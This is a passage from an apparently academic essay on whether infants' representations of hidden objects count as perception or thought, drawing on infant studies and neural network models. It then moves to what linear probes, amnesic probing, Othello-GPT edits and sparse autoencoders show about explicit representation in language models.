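Hochmann considers whether infants might have a symbol for "same" but not for "all". He replies that such infants should still have noticed the odd syllable when the strings varied in length from two to four syllables. That isn't obvious, because the string AAB also begins with two identical syllables, so it would satisfy an infant who expected only a matching pair somewhere in it. His stronger reply is that relational matching doesn't require "all", so lacking "all" wouldn't explain why children fail at it.

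(X X) may not be a perceptual representation, even if infants lack a symbol for "same". Carey classifies it as iconic because the repeated X mirrors the repeated syllable. But Hochmann points out that X can't be just a perceptual image, because it applies to syllables that sound different. A schema made of variables could also be a symbolic code with a very small vocabulary. Hochmann presents his results as evidence of how infants think without words.

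### Discrete symbols in vision

Carey's argument also requires perception to have only iconic formats, which Hafri, Green and Firestone (2023) deny in *Compositionality in Visual Perception*. They argue that some visual representations have separate parts that combine systematically, much as words do. For example, vision can represent the parts of a shape, so that a hand looks like the same arrangement of parts when the fingers move. Vision also seems to represent relations between objects separately from the objects, including which object has which role. A cat on a mat and a mat on a cat involve the same objects and relation, but the roles are reversed. Representing a role independently of what fills it is called role-filler independence.

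In one experiment, people saw a series of photographs of two men and had to report where a particular man was in each. They were slower when his role had switched since the last photograph, for example from pushing the other man to being kicked by him, although the task didn't require them to notice who was doing what.

Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024) tested role-filler independence more directly in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*. They asked 200 adults online to look for one photograph, such as a phone in a basket, among other photographs of household objects in or on one another, each shown for 1.1 seconds. Participants made few mistakes, but they were more likely to mistake a photograph for the target if it showed the same relation between different objects. For example, someone looking for the phone in the basket was more likely to respond to a knife in a cup than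 to a marker on a garbage can.

Participants in this experiment might have attended to the relations deliberately, because they sometimes had to distinguish, for example, a knife in a cup from the same knife on the same cup. A second experiment with 225 participants removed such cases, so that participants only had to recognise the objects, and the confusion remained. Only 15% mentioned "in" or "on" when asked afterwards to guess the categories of photograph. Further experiments controlled for other features of the images.

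Another explanation is that vision represents a relation by dropping most of the information about the objects, leaving something like two empty object-files with one inside the other. Hafri, Bonner and colleagues reply that participants must have kept information about the objects, because they wrongly responded to 42% of photographs that showed the target's objects in the other relation, compared with about 1% of those in which both the objects and the relation were different. But the researchers also found that low-level features such as texture probably caused most of these mistakes, so their reply rules out only an extreme version of the explanation. The confusion between relations was also a small effect, and the participants were all adult native English speakers who had long known the words "in" and "on". Showing that vision has this ability before language would require a similar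 result in infants.

In *Perceptual Pluralism*, Quilty-Dunn concludes from evidence like this that perception uses both iconic and language-like formats. He argues that perception can represent objects as a picture does, with several properties bound up in each part, and can also represent a property on its own, as the word "checkered" does. In his view, thought uses this second format too, which would explain how we can form beliefs about what we see so quickly, without first translating the perception into another format.

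If he is right, we can't use format to separate perception from thought. Carey agrees that an iconic representation could belong to either, and a language-like one could too. The border might instead depend on how the mind processes representations, such as whether the processing is encapsulated. This makes the agreement between Carey and *Core Perception* less impressive than it looks. Carey classifies core knowledge as perception because of its format, but Hafri and Firestone, who helped write *Core Perception*, deny that perception has only that format.

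There is more agreement about negation. Hafri, Green and Firestone accept that perception may be able to represent an object as red but unable to represent it as "not red", and that it may lack other logical connectives too. Negation is therefore a narrower mark of thought than propositional format. Perception could have a separate symbol for a relation, so a symbol that can also combine with "not" would be better evidence of thought.

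### Categories without symbols

It isn't clear what it would take for all perception to be iconic. The philosopher Ned Block, whose account Carey draws on, defends the claim that all perception is iconic. On his definition, as Gross explains in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, changing an iconic representation by some amount must change what it represents by a corresponding amount, and relations among representations must mirror relations among the properties represented. The representations don't need picture-like parts. The height of the mercury in a thermometer meets these conditions. So might a firing rate in the brain that stands for a length of time, even though a rate of 50 spikes per second doesn't contain a rate of 17 as a part.

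But Block also thinks we perceive things as faces or as objects, and these categories don't seem to come in degrees, since one thing isn't more of a face than another. Gross considers dropping the reference to degrees and requiring only that representations form a family whose arrangement mirrors that of the properties they represent. This would work for speech sounds, which are more or less similar to one another, but it isn't clear what family "object" would belong to. That gap is awkward for an account of core knowledge, because the hidden-box experiments are about the category "object".

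Block also argues from studies of infants that perception can represent categories without using concepts. From about four months, infants respond more to a difference between a blue and a green than to an equally large difference between two blues. But in some experiments, infants almost a year old don't look longer when an object goes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, although they do if its shape changes. Block concludes that infants perceive colour categories but don't have concepts of them, or at least don't use those concepts in these experiments.

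In *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, E. J. Green thinks both halves of this argument fail. The infants' colour vision may be biased towards typical shades, such as a typical blue and a typical green. A colour just on the blue side of the border would then look bluer than it is, and one just on the green side would look greener, so the two would look more different than they are. Infants could be sensitive to the border in this way without representing the category "blue". To represent it explicitly, on Green's definition, they would need a representation with a separable part that means "blue" and nothing more specific.

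In the experiments with hidden objects, infants may have found the colour changes less striking. Kaldy and Blaser first identified shape and colour differences that attracted nine-month-olds' attention equally well. When they used these differences to change an object behind a screen, the infants looked longer after both kinds of change. Green takes this as evidence that infants spontaneously use concepts of colour, but he grants that this assumes their expectations about objects are conceptual. Someone who thinks those expectations belong to vision needn't accept his conclusion.

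Green's distinction between being sensitive to a category and representing it also matters for causes, agents and objects. In joint work, he distinguishes implicit from explicit perceptual abstraction and proposes an empirical test to tell them apart. He and his co-author suggest that explicit abstraction uses concepts, while implicit abstraction can do without them. One could test whether the effect of seeing one shade of blue carries over equally to other blues, however similar they are. If it did, that would suggest a separate representation of "blue", whereas an effect that weakened for less similar shades could come from representations of the shades alone. Adaptation to collisions shows that vision is sensitive to something about causes, but without a test of this kind, it doesn't show that vision explicitly represents "cause".

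### What the representation is for

Some critics think that classifying core knowledge as perception misses the important questions. *Core perception needs substance, not boundaries* (2026) asks why we should impose a sharp boundary between perception and cognition, and whether research on how people represent objects could show how the mind connects them. *"Core perception" cannot ignore issues of conceptual content and functional role* (2026) objects that Bai and colleagues set aside what core representations are about and what role they play in the mind.

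Carey relied on these two considerations in her earlier work. They are harder to dismiss than her old arguments from abstractness, because the signatures of perception mostly concern how a representation arises. An encapsulated process could give an infant a record of each hidden cracker, and the infant could then use these records to add, compare and choose. Whether that makes the records thought-like depends on how many other things the infant can do with them, and we can't learn that from a single task.

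*The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition* argues that core representations of objects resemble beliefs in another way, because they can be justified or unjustified despite having many features typical of perception. We can call a belief unjustified if someone formed it badly, but on the traditional view, it makes no sense to say this about a perception. If a stick in water looks bent to you, for example, you haven't reasoned badly. If the paper is right, an infant's expectation that the box is still behind the screen could be reasonable or unreasonable, even if it came from vision.

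## The view that the difference is one of degree

The first two views both assume a border between perception and thought, but disagree about which side core knowledge falls on. A third view replaces the border with a difference of degree. An infant's representation of a hidden object might start out weak and get stronger over many months, until it can do everything we expect of a thought. There would then be no exact age at which infants begin to think about hidden objects.

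This view could explain why infants register hidden objects in looking tests months before they start retrieving them at about eight months. The usual explanation is that younger infants can't yet organise the actions needed to retrieve them. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) tested that explanation in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* and proposed a different one.

### Pulling a towel to get a toy

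The experimenters first taught twelve 7-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. They then put a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the toy. The same pull worked in both cases, so if infants had only lacked the action, the opaque screen should have made no difference. Half of the trials had no toy, to measure how often infants pulled the towel anyway.

With the transparent screen, infants pulled the towel in on 2.75 more trials out of seven when there was a toy than when there wasn't. With the opaque screen, the difference was only 0.67. Perhaps they took the opaque screen for a wall, or needed to see the toy coming closer to keep pulling. So in a second experiment, another 12 infants pressed a button that immediately made the toy slide out under the screen. The differences were 0.92 with the transparent screen and −0.17 with the opaque one. A third group learned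 to press the button without any toys, equally often with each screen, so they had no extra practice with visible toys. The differences were 1.75 and 0.08.

The groups were small, and about half of the infants recruited dropped out, mostly because they never learned the action. The first two results are only just significant on a one-tailed test. But the pattern is the same each time, and lack of motivation doesn't easily explain it. In the third experiment, infants facing the opaque screen pressed the button on about half of the trials, whether or not there was a toy behind the screen.

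Infants of about five months do reach for objects in the dark. This might seem to favour the usual answer, since reaching in the dark takes only a single action. Munakata and colleagues reply that a screen provides visual evidence that the toy isn't there, whereas darkness provides no evidence either way. A weak representation might be enough to guide a reach in the dark but not to override the sight of a screen.

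### A network that predicts a hidden ball

To show how a representation could be too weak to guide reaching, they trained a small neural network on a simulated display seven places wide. A ball sits still while a barrier moves in front of it, waits, and moves back. The network has 14 input units, one for each place in a near plane, where the barrier moves, and one for each place in a far plane, where the ball sits. When the barrier covers the ball, the ball's unit switches off, so the input is the same as if no ball were there.

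The input feeds a layer of 15 units, which also receives a running record of its own past activity. If *h* is the layer's activity and *c* is the record, then at each time step

*c*(*t*) = 0.5 *c*(*t* − 1) + 0.5 *h*(*t*)

and the record feeds back into the layer at the next step. This loop makes the network recurrent, and it is the only way a hidden ball can affect what happens later. Any trace of the ball in the record would halve at each step if nothing renewed it. To do well, the network has to acquire connections that keep renewing it.

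At each step the network predicts the next input. The learning algorithm compares the prediction with the input that follows and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. Nobody programs a rule that hidden objects continue to exist. Each round of training has 20 events, divided equally between a ball with a barrier, a barrier alone, a ball alone and an empty display. The ball stays hidden for between three and seven steps.

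The researchers measured the network's sensitivity to the hidden ball just before the ball was due to reappear:

sensitivity = (prediction for the ball's unit when a ball is hidden) − (the same prediction when there is no ball)

A score of 0 means the hidden ball makes no difference to the prediction, and a score of 1 means the network distinguishes the two cases perfectly. In 20 runs with different random starting connections, sensitivity rose gradually over training and was always greater for shorter occlusions. Adele Diamond had found something similar in infants, who often search for a toy where they previously found it even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. The delay needed to produce this error grew by about two seconds a month, from under two seconds before seven and a half months of age to over ten seconds at twelve months.

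Munakata and colleagues also isolated the network's internal response to the ball. They recorded the activity of the 15 units with a ball and barrier, then subtracted their activity at the same moment with a barrier alone. Early in training, the resulting pattern was clear while the ball was visible but faded when the barrier covered it. With more training, the pattern for a hidden ball became more like the pattern for a visible one. This is the paper's best evidence for a difference of degree, because the network comes to represent hidden and visible balls in much the same way. But the similarity was measured with a dot product, which falls if a pattern gets weaker and also if it changes direction. A low score could mean either a faint copy of the visible ball's pattern or a different kind of representation. The paper's diagrams of individual units suggest it was mostly a faint copy.

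The network's abilities are narrow. In another version, each of 35 objects activated its own combination of three units out of seven. The network did almost as well with five objects left out of its training, but these shared units with the objects it was trained on. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that such a network wouldn't work with a barrier that stayed still or came from the other side. Munakata and colleagues accept this but expect that broader experience and a more structured network would help.

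Spelke, in *Nativism, Empiricism, and Knowledge* (1998), lists the theory of Munakata and colleagues among those according to which infants learn to represent objects entirely from experience. She argues that the infant studies neither favour such theories nor rule out any other position between wholly learned and wholly unlearned. But whether representations come in degrees is a separate question from whether infants learn to form them. Munakata and colleagues allow that a tendency to behave as if hidden objects persist might be present at birth.

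### Strong enough for looking but not for reaching

A simple example shows how one representation could produce success in one task and failure in another. Suppose that a trace starts at a strength of 1 and keeps a fixed fraction of its strength at each step, and that looking longer requires a strength of at least 0.05, while reaching requires at least 0.5. The table shows what follows from these invented numbers.

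| Steps since the object disappeared | Trace that keeps 0.9 per step | Trace that keeps 0.6 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90: looking and reaching | 0.60: looking and reaching |
| 5 | 0.59: looking and reaching | 0.08: looking only |
| 7 | 0.48: looking only | 0.03: neither |

After five steps, an infant with the weaker trace would look longer at an impossible event but wouldn't reach for the object. Her trace differs from the stronger one only in how fast it fades, so her behavior doesn't show that she perceives the object without thinking about it, whereas an infant with the stronger trace thinks about it. If there is only one trace, whatever is strong enough for reaching must also be strong enough for looking. This leads to the risky prediction that no infant will reach correctly for an object but fail to register its absence after the same delay.

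Munakata and colleagues built this idea into their network by adding another output to represent reaching. It received input from the same 15 units and was also trained to predict the display, but it began learning later and learned at a tenth of the speed. At one stage of training, the original output was sensitive to the hidden ball while the reaching output was sensitive only to a visible one, which matches the behaviour of 7-month-olds.

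They then froze parts of the network when the reaching output had just begun to respond to the hidden ball. When they froze the connections to that output and let the representation keep improving, reaching improved about as much as in the normal network. When they froze the representation instead, the reaching output got better at using it, but longer occlusions still caused problems. So infants *could* begin reaching for hidden objects just because their representations get stronger.

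The simulation doesn't show that this happens in infants. The researchers built in the delay in reaching as a stand-in for whatever makes reaching harder. They also say they have no reason to prefer their account to one in which looking and reaching depend on separate representations, perhaps in different visual pathways of the brain. In another account they consider, only reaching needs a trace that stays active, while looking can depend on lasting changes in how the brain responds when the object's place comes back into view.

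### How infants come to see objects persist

Other evidence for gradual improvement comes from experiments in which infants don't have to reach for anything. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2014), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, describe a series of these. In the first, infants watched a ball move back and forth behind a screen until they got used to it. The researchers then removed the screen, and the ball either moved continuously or vanished and reappeared where the edges of the screen had been. Six-month-olds looked longer at the broken path, so they had presumably seen the original path as continuous. Four-month-olds looked longer at the continuous one, as if they had seen the ball go out of existence and come back.

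With a screen only slightly wider than the ball, four-month-olds responded as the six-month-olds had, but two-month-olds showed no preference. At intermediate widths, four-month-olds' preferences changed steadily instead of switching at one width. Bremner and colleagues conclude that the perception of continuity comes in degrees. But group averages could also change steadily if each infant had a sharp limit and the limits differed between infants.

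The four-month-olds did better when the ball was hidden for either a shorter time or a shorter distance. They failed if the ball changed direction behind the screen, even when they could see a surface it might have bounced off. If a sound moved with the ball, infants perceived the ball's path as continuous behind wider screens than they could by sight alone. So persistence may depend on information from more than one sense well before anything we would want to call thought.

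Bremner and colleagues would extend this account to the drawbridge experiment. On their view, infants perceive the box as persisting because they see the screen gradually cover it. But the experiments with moving balls don't test this directly, and the researchers say they may be able to demonstrate it.

Even if infants' perception of persistence improves by degrees, a difference in kind between perception and concepts could still appear later in development. Bremner and colleagues leave open when and how infants acquire a concept of object permanence, though they expect it to develop from perception.

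### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

A representation can become stronger without becoming available for new uses. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposes that knowledge becomes available through representational redescription, in which information already in a mind later becomes explicit knowledge to that mind.

Her theory has an implicit level and several explicit ones. At the implicit level, knowledge is part of a procedure, and the only way to use it is to run the procedure. For example, someone who has learned a piano piece by repetition may be able to play it only from the beginning. At the first explicit level, the mind has redescribed some of this knowledge in a simpler form that other processes can use, although the person isn't aware of it. Higher levels allow conscious access, and eventually verbal report. Brook's *Cascade-Correlation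 as a Model of Representational Redescription* describes the result as a hierarchy of increasingly explicit and accessible representations. Like Munakata's account, this one has no single point at which perception becomes thought. But each step produces a new representation, whereas further training of Munakata's network mostly strengthens the one it has.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, applied the theory to neural networks. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes their claim that an ordinary network acquires "knowledge in the system" but not yet "knowledge to the system". Such a network stores everything it has learned about a subject in the same connections, so it practically cannot use one part of that knowledge without the rest.

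Munakata's network contains an example of each. The active trace of the ball is available to some extent, since two outputs can use it. The regularity that hidden balls reappear is stored in the connections, and no other part of the network can take it as input and apply it to something else. Munakata and colleagues similarly suggest that infants may behave in accordance with a principle of object permanence without consulting it, just as planets follow Kepler's laws without consulting them. Even the ball's trace is available only to outputs trained to use it. The prediction output's learning did not help the reaching output, which had to learn its own connections from scratch.

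McClelland recalls in *Taking Development Seriously* that Karmiloff-Smith had much the same complaint about his earlier models. She thought the models captured implicit knowledge but not its redescription, which mattered more to her.

It is less clear what a network would need to redescribe its knowledge. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith considered copying a trained network and stripping the copy down to its essentials, so that the original could keep doing its old task while the copy provided material for new, structured representations. They thought the ability to redescribe knowledge comes before language and that some other mammals may share it. Dennett speculates that it depends on learning a language. On his account, a child who hears "Hot!" near the stove may repeat the word before she understands it, and the word then gives her something she can store, recall and compare with other things.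 He contrasts her with a polar bear, which is very good at dealing with snow but has no way to consider snow in general. He also warns against exaggerating how closely implicit knowledge is tied to the task it was learned for, because a trained pianist will probably find organ pedals easier than a beginner would, even though she has trained only her hands.

Carassa and Tirassa argue that Karmiloff-Smith's theory is about how we use knowledge, not how we represent it. If so, a representation might become more thought-like without changing, just because more processes gained access to it. Browne (1997), in *Putting knowledge to work*, attributes the flexibility of explicit knowledge to its articulation and its integration with other knowledge in inference, and sees no clear role for consciousness in explaining that flexibility. On his account, the ability to combine representations matters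 more than their strength.

### Whether strength explains combination

The 35-object version of the network shows why a stronger trace may not be enough for combination. Suppose that one object activates units 1, 2 and 3, and another activates units 4, 5 and 6. Presenting both at once would activate all six units. An object with units 1, 2 and 4 and another with units 3, 5 and 6 would produce the same pattern, as would eight other pairs. Making the six activations stronger or longer-lasting wouldn't help to determine which pair was present. For that, the network needs binding, a link that records which features belong to which object. Giving each object its own set of units, for example, could provide this link, but it would change the network's structure rather than the strength of its representations.

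Some of the failures in children also seem to have little to do with fading. In the tasks Hochmann discusses, young children who can't match two triangles with two squares can see all the shapes the whole time. The reply that they represent the relation "same" only weakly assumes they already have a separate representation of it, which Hochmann denies.

The strength account also has difficulty explaining why infants use height in tests with screens months before they use it in tests with containers. Both tests measure looking, so the delay can't be because the container tests require a harder response. Containers may require a stronger representation of height, but without an independent reason to expect this, the strength account could fit any order in which infants passed the tests.

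Someone who thinks the difference is one of degree can say that binding and symbols develop gradually, through the same small changes in connections that strengthened the ball's trace. The evidence doesn't rule this out, and it would explain why no one can name the age at which thought begins. But gradual learning could still produce a system that can do something new in kind, such as represent that the ball is *not* behind the screen. Munakata and colleagues don't claim to have explained this. They note that adults have an explicit understanding of permanence that doesn't depend on keeping a particular object in mind, and they leave open when infants acquire it.

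## What a probe shows, and what it leaves open

Munakata's network had only 15 internal units, so the researchers could look at each one. Language models have much larger activations, so researchers usually have to rely on probes. But a probe that correctly outputs "the ball is in the box" may be reading an explicit representation of the ball's location, or it may be computing the location from an implicit encoding. To tell which, we need to know what makes information explicit.

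### How cheaply the system can use it

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that information is explicit to the extent that a system can quickly access and use it. For example, "5" and "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but the second is less explicit because most readers have to calculate before they can use it. Someone who has memorized the powers of five might read it almost as fast as the numeral. On this account, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the system as well as on what it stores.

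*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) attributes the older view to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn: a content is explicit if it has its own physical symbol, as a word has its own place on a page. Kirsh kept part of this view by requiring that the system be able to separate one symbol easily from another, but he also required it to read a symbol in constant time, meaning within a fixed number of steps. By that standard, hardly any sentence would represent its meaning explicitly, because people take longer to understand longer sentences.

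Steiner objects that ease of use depends on the abilities of the system, when the question was about the representation. Suppose an infant's visual system keeps an active record of a hidden object, and the record influences where the infant looks but is unavailable to any other process. By that standard, the record would count as implicit because so little of the mind can use it, even though it has its own vehicle. A fact you could easily recall would count as explicit even while you were asleep. Steiner instead requires a distinct pattern of activity that has the function of carrying the content at that moment. The pattern can share neurons with other patterns, as long as no two contents have exactly the same vehicle.

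*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a middle position. It sets a requirement on structure and also treats explicitness as a matter of degree. Both matter for networks, because a content that is easy to read out may not have a vehicle of its own, and the network can't benefit from a vehicle that later layers can't use.

### Two bits and their XOR

Suppose the ball in Ana's story starts in either the box or the cupboard, and someone may then move it to the other one. A tiny network has two units. Unit *a* is 1 if the ball started in the box, and unit *b* is 1 if someone moved it. The ball ends up in the box if exactly one of these things happened, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of *a* and *b*.

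| Started in the box (*a*) | Someone moved it (*b*) | Now in the box (*a* XOR *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two units determine where the ball is, but no linear probe can read it from them. Such a probe computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and outputs "in the box" if the result is above zero. To get the two middle rows right, it needs *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and *w*₁ + *c* > 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0. To get the first and last rows right, it needs *c* < 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* < 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* < 0. No values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *c* satisfy both. So when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also stresses. A probe with a hidden layer could get all four rows right, but only by computing the XOR itself.

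Now add a third unit that is 1 when the ball is in the box. A linear probe can read this unit and ignore the others. The network has the same information as before, but in a more usable format. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the retina as a real example. Its signals carry information about which object you are looking at, but the brain has to do a lot of processing before it can use that information. Neuroscientists often call information explicit if a single further stage of neurons could read it, and they use linear probes to test for this. Baker and colleagues warn that this assumes something about what the reader can decode. For example, an encrypted file is usable to anyone who has the key.

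The linear test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose the third unit is 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1. Then *a* + *b* − 2 × (third unit) equals the XOR of *a* and *b*, so a linear probe succeeds even though no single unit stands for the ball being in the box. From the same three units, a linear probe can read all 16 of the yes-or-no properties that two bits can have. If we counted each combination of units it uses as a vehicle, we would have to say that the network explicitly represents all 16 properties, which would be odd.

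The same thing happens on a larger scale. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed a network 256 random functions of two hidden numbers, then used a linear probe to try to recover the two numbers from its activations. When the network was about 100 units wide, the probe was almost perfect even on an untrained network with random weights. To distinguish trained networks from random ones, they reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers could explain. In networks of 1,024 units, the two numbers explained 99% of the variation in one trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without it, and about 20% in the random one. The large pretrained vision models they tested fell between a random network and one organised around the probed properties.

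That is a useful warning about linear probes, but a small share of the variation wouldn't be strong evidence against a representation in a language model, because the activation at the end of Ana's story has to encode much more than the ball's location. Kutluozen and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing each score with the highest the model could have achieved.

### Whether the probe learned the task

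Researchers worried about powerful probes well before that. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they made up a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. A probe can do well at this only by recognising the words and memorising their labels. They then defined

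selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes, with these results in percentage points:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was no better than the linear one at the real task, but it could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Comparing probes by selectivity, the gap between their accuracy on real and arbitrary labels, can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

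Other researchers have criticised the control task itself. It gives "love" only one label, although the word can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), this makes the task unlike real language, because the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the model for the label. This probe scored 74.5% on the control task, so it ranked worst for selectivity among the probes tested, but a different comparison in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

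*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference is too strong if the control tests for only one shortcut. In Ana's story, a probe could beat a random-label control and still be responding only to the nouns.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design a control for a particular shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They scored each probe by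 how often it ranked a success above a failure, where chance is 0.5. In the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

### Removing a property

Even a highly selective probe can't tell us whether the network uses what the probe reads. To find out, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the words on both sides. Their method trains a linear probe for the property, then removes the direction that it found. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

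*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

They then trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the stripped activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. If BERT had been using the property, its predictions should get worse.

A linear probe predicted correctly 85% of the time whether a word began a phrase and 83% of the time whether it ended one, compared with about 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information didn't reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% for phrase beginnings and to 94.3% for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one.

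In that experiment, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in training, removing the directions for the two kinds of phrase boundary lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little, but far less than the probes' accuracy suggests.

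Parts of speech seemed to matter much more. When the researchers removed 12 broad categories such as noun and verb, word prediction fell from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. But their method often removed too much. Removing the grammatical relations between words took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which would probably harm performance on almost any task.

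*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the tests and compares the method with more precise ones. Mean projection, for example, takes the average activation of the words with a given label, subtracts the average for all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It removes only one direction per label, or 12 for the broad parts of speech. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

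| Property removed | Original method, rerun | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

In two of the three reruns of the original method, random removal did more damage than removing the property, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With mean projection, removing the property always did more damage than random removal. These effects are smaller than the original ones but much more convincing. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the network the correct labels again, accuracy recovered to about 97%, which suggests that the missing labels had caused the drop.

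A network can also recover a property after we remove it. In the network with units for *a*, *b* and their XOR, mean projection would remove only the XOR unit, and no linear probe could then find the ball. But *a* and *b* would remain, so a later layer could recompute the ball's location. If behaviour didn't change, we couldn't conclude that it didn't depend on the location.

### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

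An edit to a representation can be more informative than a removal, because researchers can predict the specific new output it should cause. The best-known edits are to Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network that Li and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. The network receives only the list of moves so far, without the rules or a view of the board, and learns to predict legal next moves. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it trained on 20 million games of random legal play.

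The moves don't directly give the colour of a disc, which may have flipped several times, but Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes that misclassified the state of a square only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision. Both results concern whether the networks contain information about the board. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the untrained baseline also doesn't settle whether the original probes computed part of the board themselves, because trained activations might just be a better starting point for that computation.

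The edits provide evidence that the network uses the board. Li and colleagues changed an activation so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, although the list of moves it had received still implied the original board. This is hard to explain if the board existed only in the probe.

At first, linear probes for black and white discs did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes do very well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. This is the XOR example again. A disc is black if either it belongs to the player about to move or White is about to move, but not both. If a network has one direction for ownership and another for whose turn it is, a linear probe can't get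 the colour from those two directions. Edits along the ownership directions also changed the predicted moves in the right way.

This greatly strengthens the evidence for an explicit representation, because each square's state has a simple vehicle that researchers can change and later layers use. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later research shows that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves.

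Early probe accuracies could be misleading, because you can predict much of an Othello board from who placed a disc on which square, even if you ignore all the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the accuracy of that prediction as the minimum a probe has to beat. The linear probe for black and white is right 74.5% of the time, which is below the minimum. The linear probe for ownership is right 98.6% of the time, which covers 92% of the distance between the minimum and a perfect score.

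It is less clear that Othello-GPT has learned the game's underlying rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained networks further on small amounts of data from new tasks and examined how they generalised. A network that has learned to think in terms of the board should also generalise in terms of the board. Instead, networks trained on Othello tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the boards were different. When trained to output the whole board, these networks often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. Similarly, networks trained on the orbits of planets predicted orbits well but didn't apply Newton's laws to new tasks.

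These findings are consistent with the results of the edits. Othello-GPT can use its board representation to predict legal moves, its only task in training, without being ready to use it for anything else. So the edits support the claim that the representation is explicit, but it would need much wider use to count as available for combination. A network might have a good representation of the board and still fail to learn a new task from little data, because such learning also depends on how training changes the weights. Even then, a representation that the network can't easily put to new uses is less like a thought.

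### Finding features without choosing them first

With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is another small network, which learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone. It rewrites each activation as

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where the *d*s are directions in the dictionary, called features, and the *f*s say how strongly each is present. Training pushes most of the *f*s to zero, so that each activation uses only a few features. The aim, as *From States to Dynamics* describes it, is for each feature to match one concept that people can interpret.

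Such a feature is a natural candidate for a separable vehicle. But researchers still have to decide what it means, usually by looking at the text that activates it. This requires the same careful comparisons as interpreting a probe.

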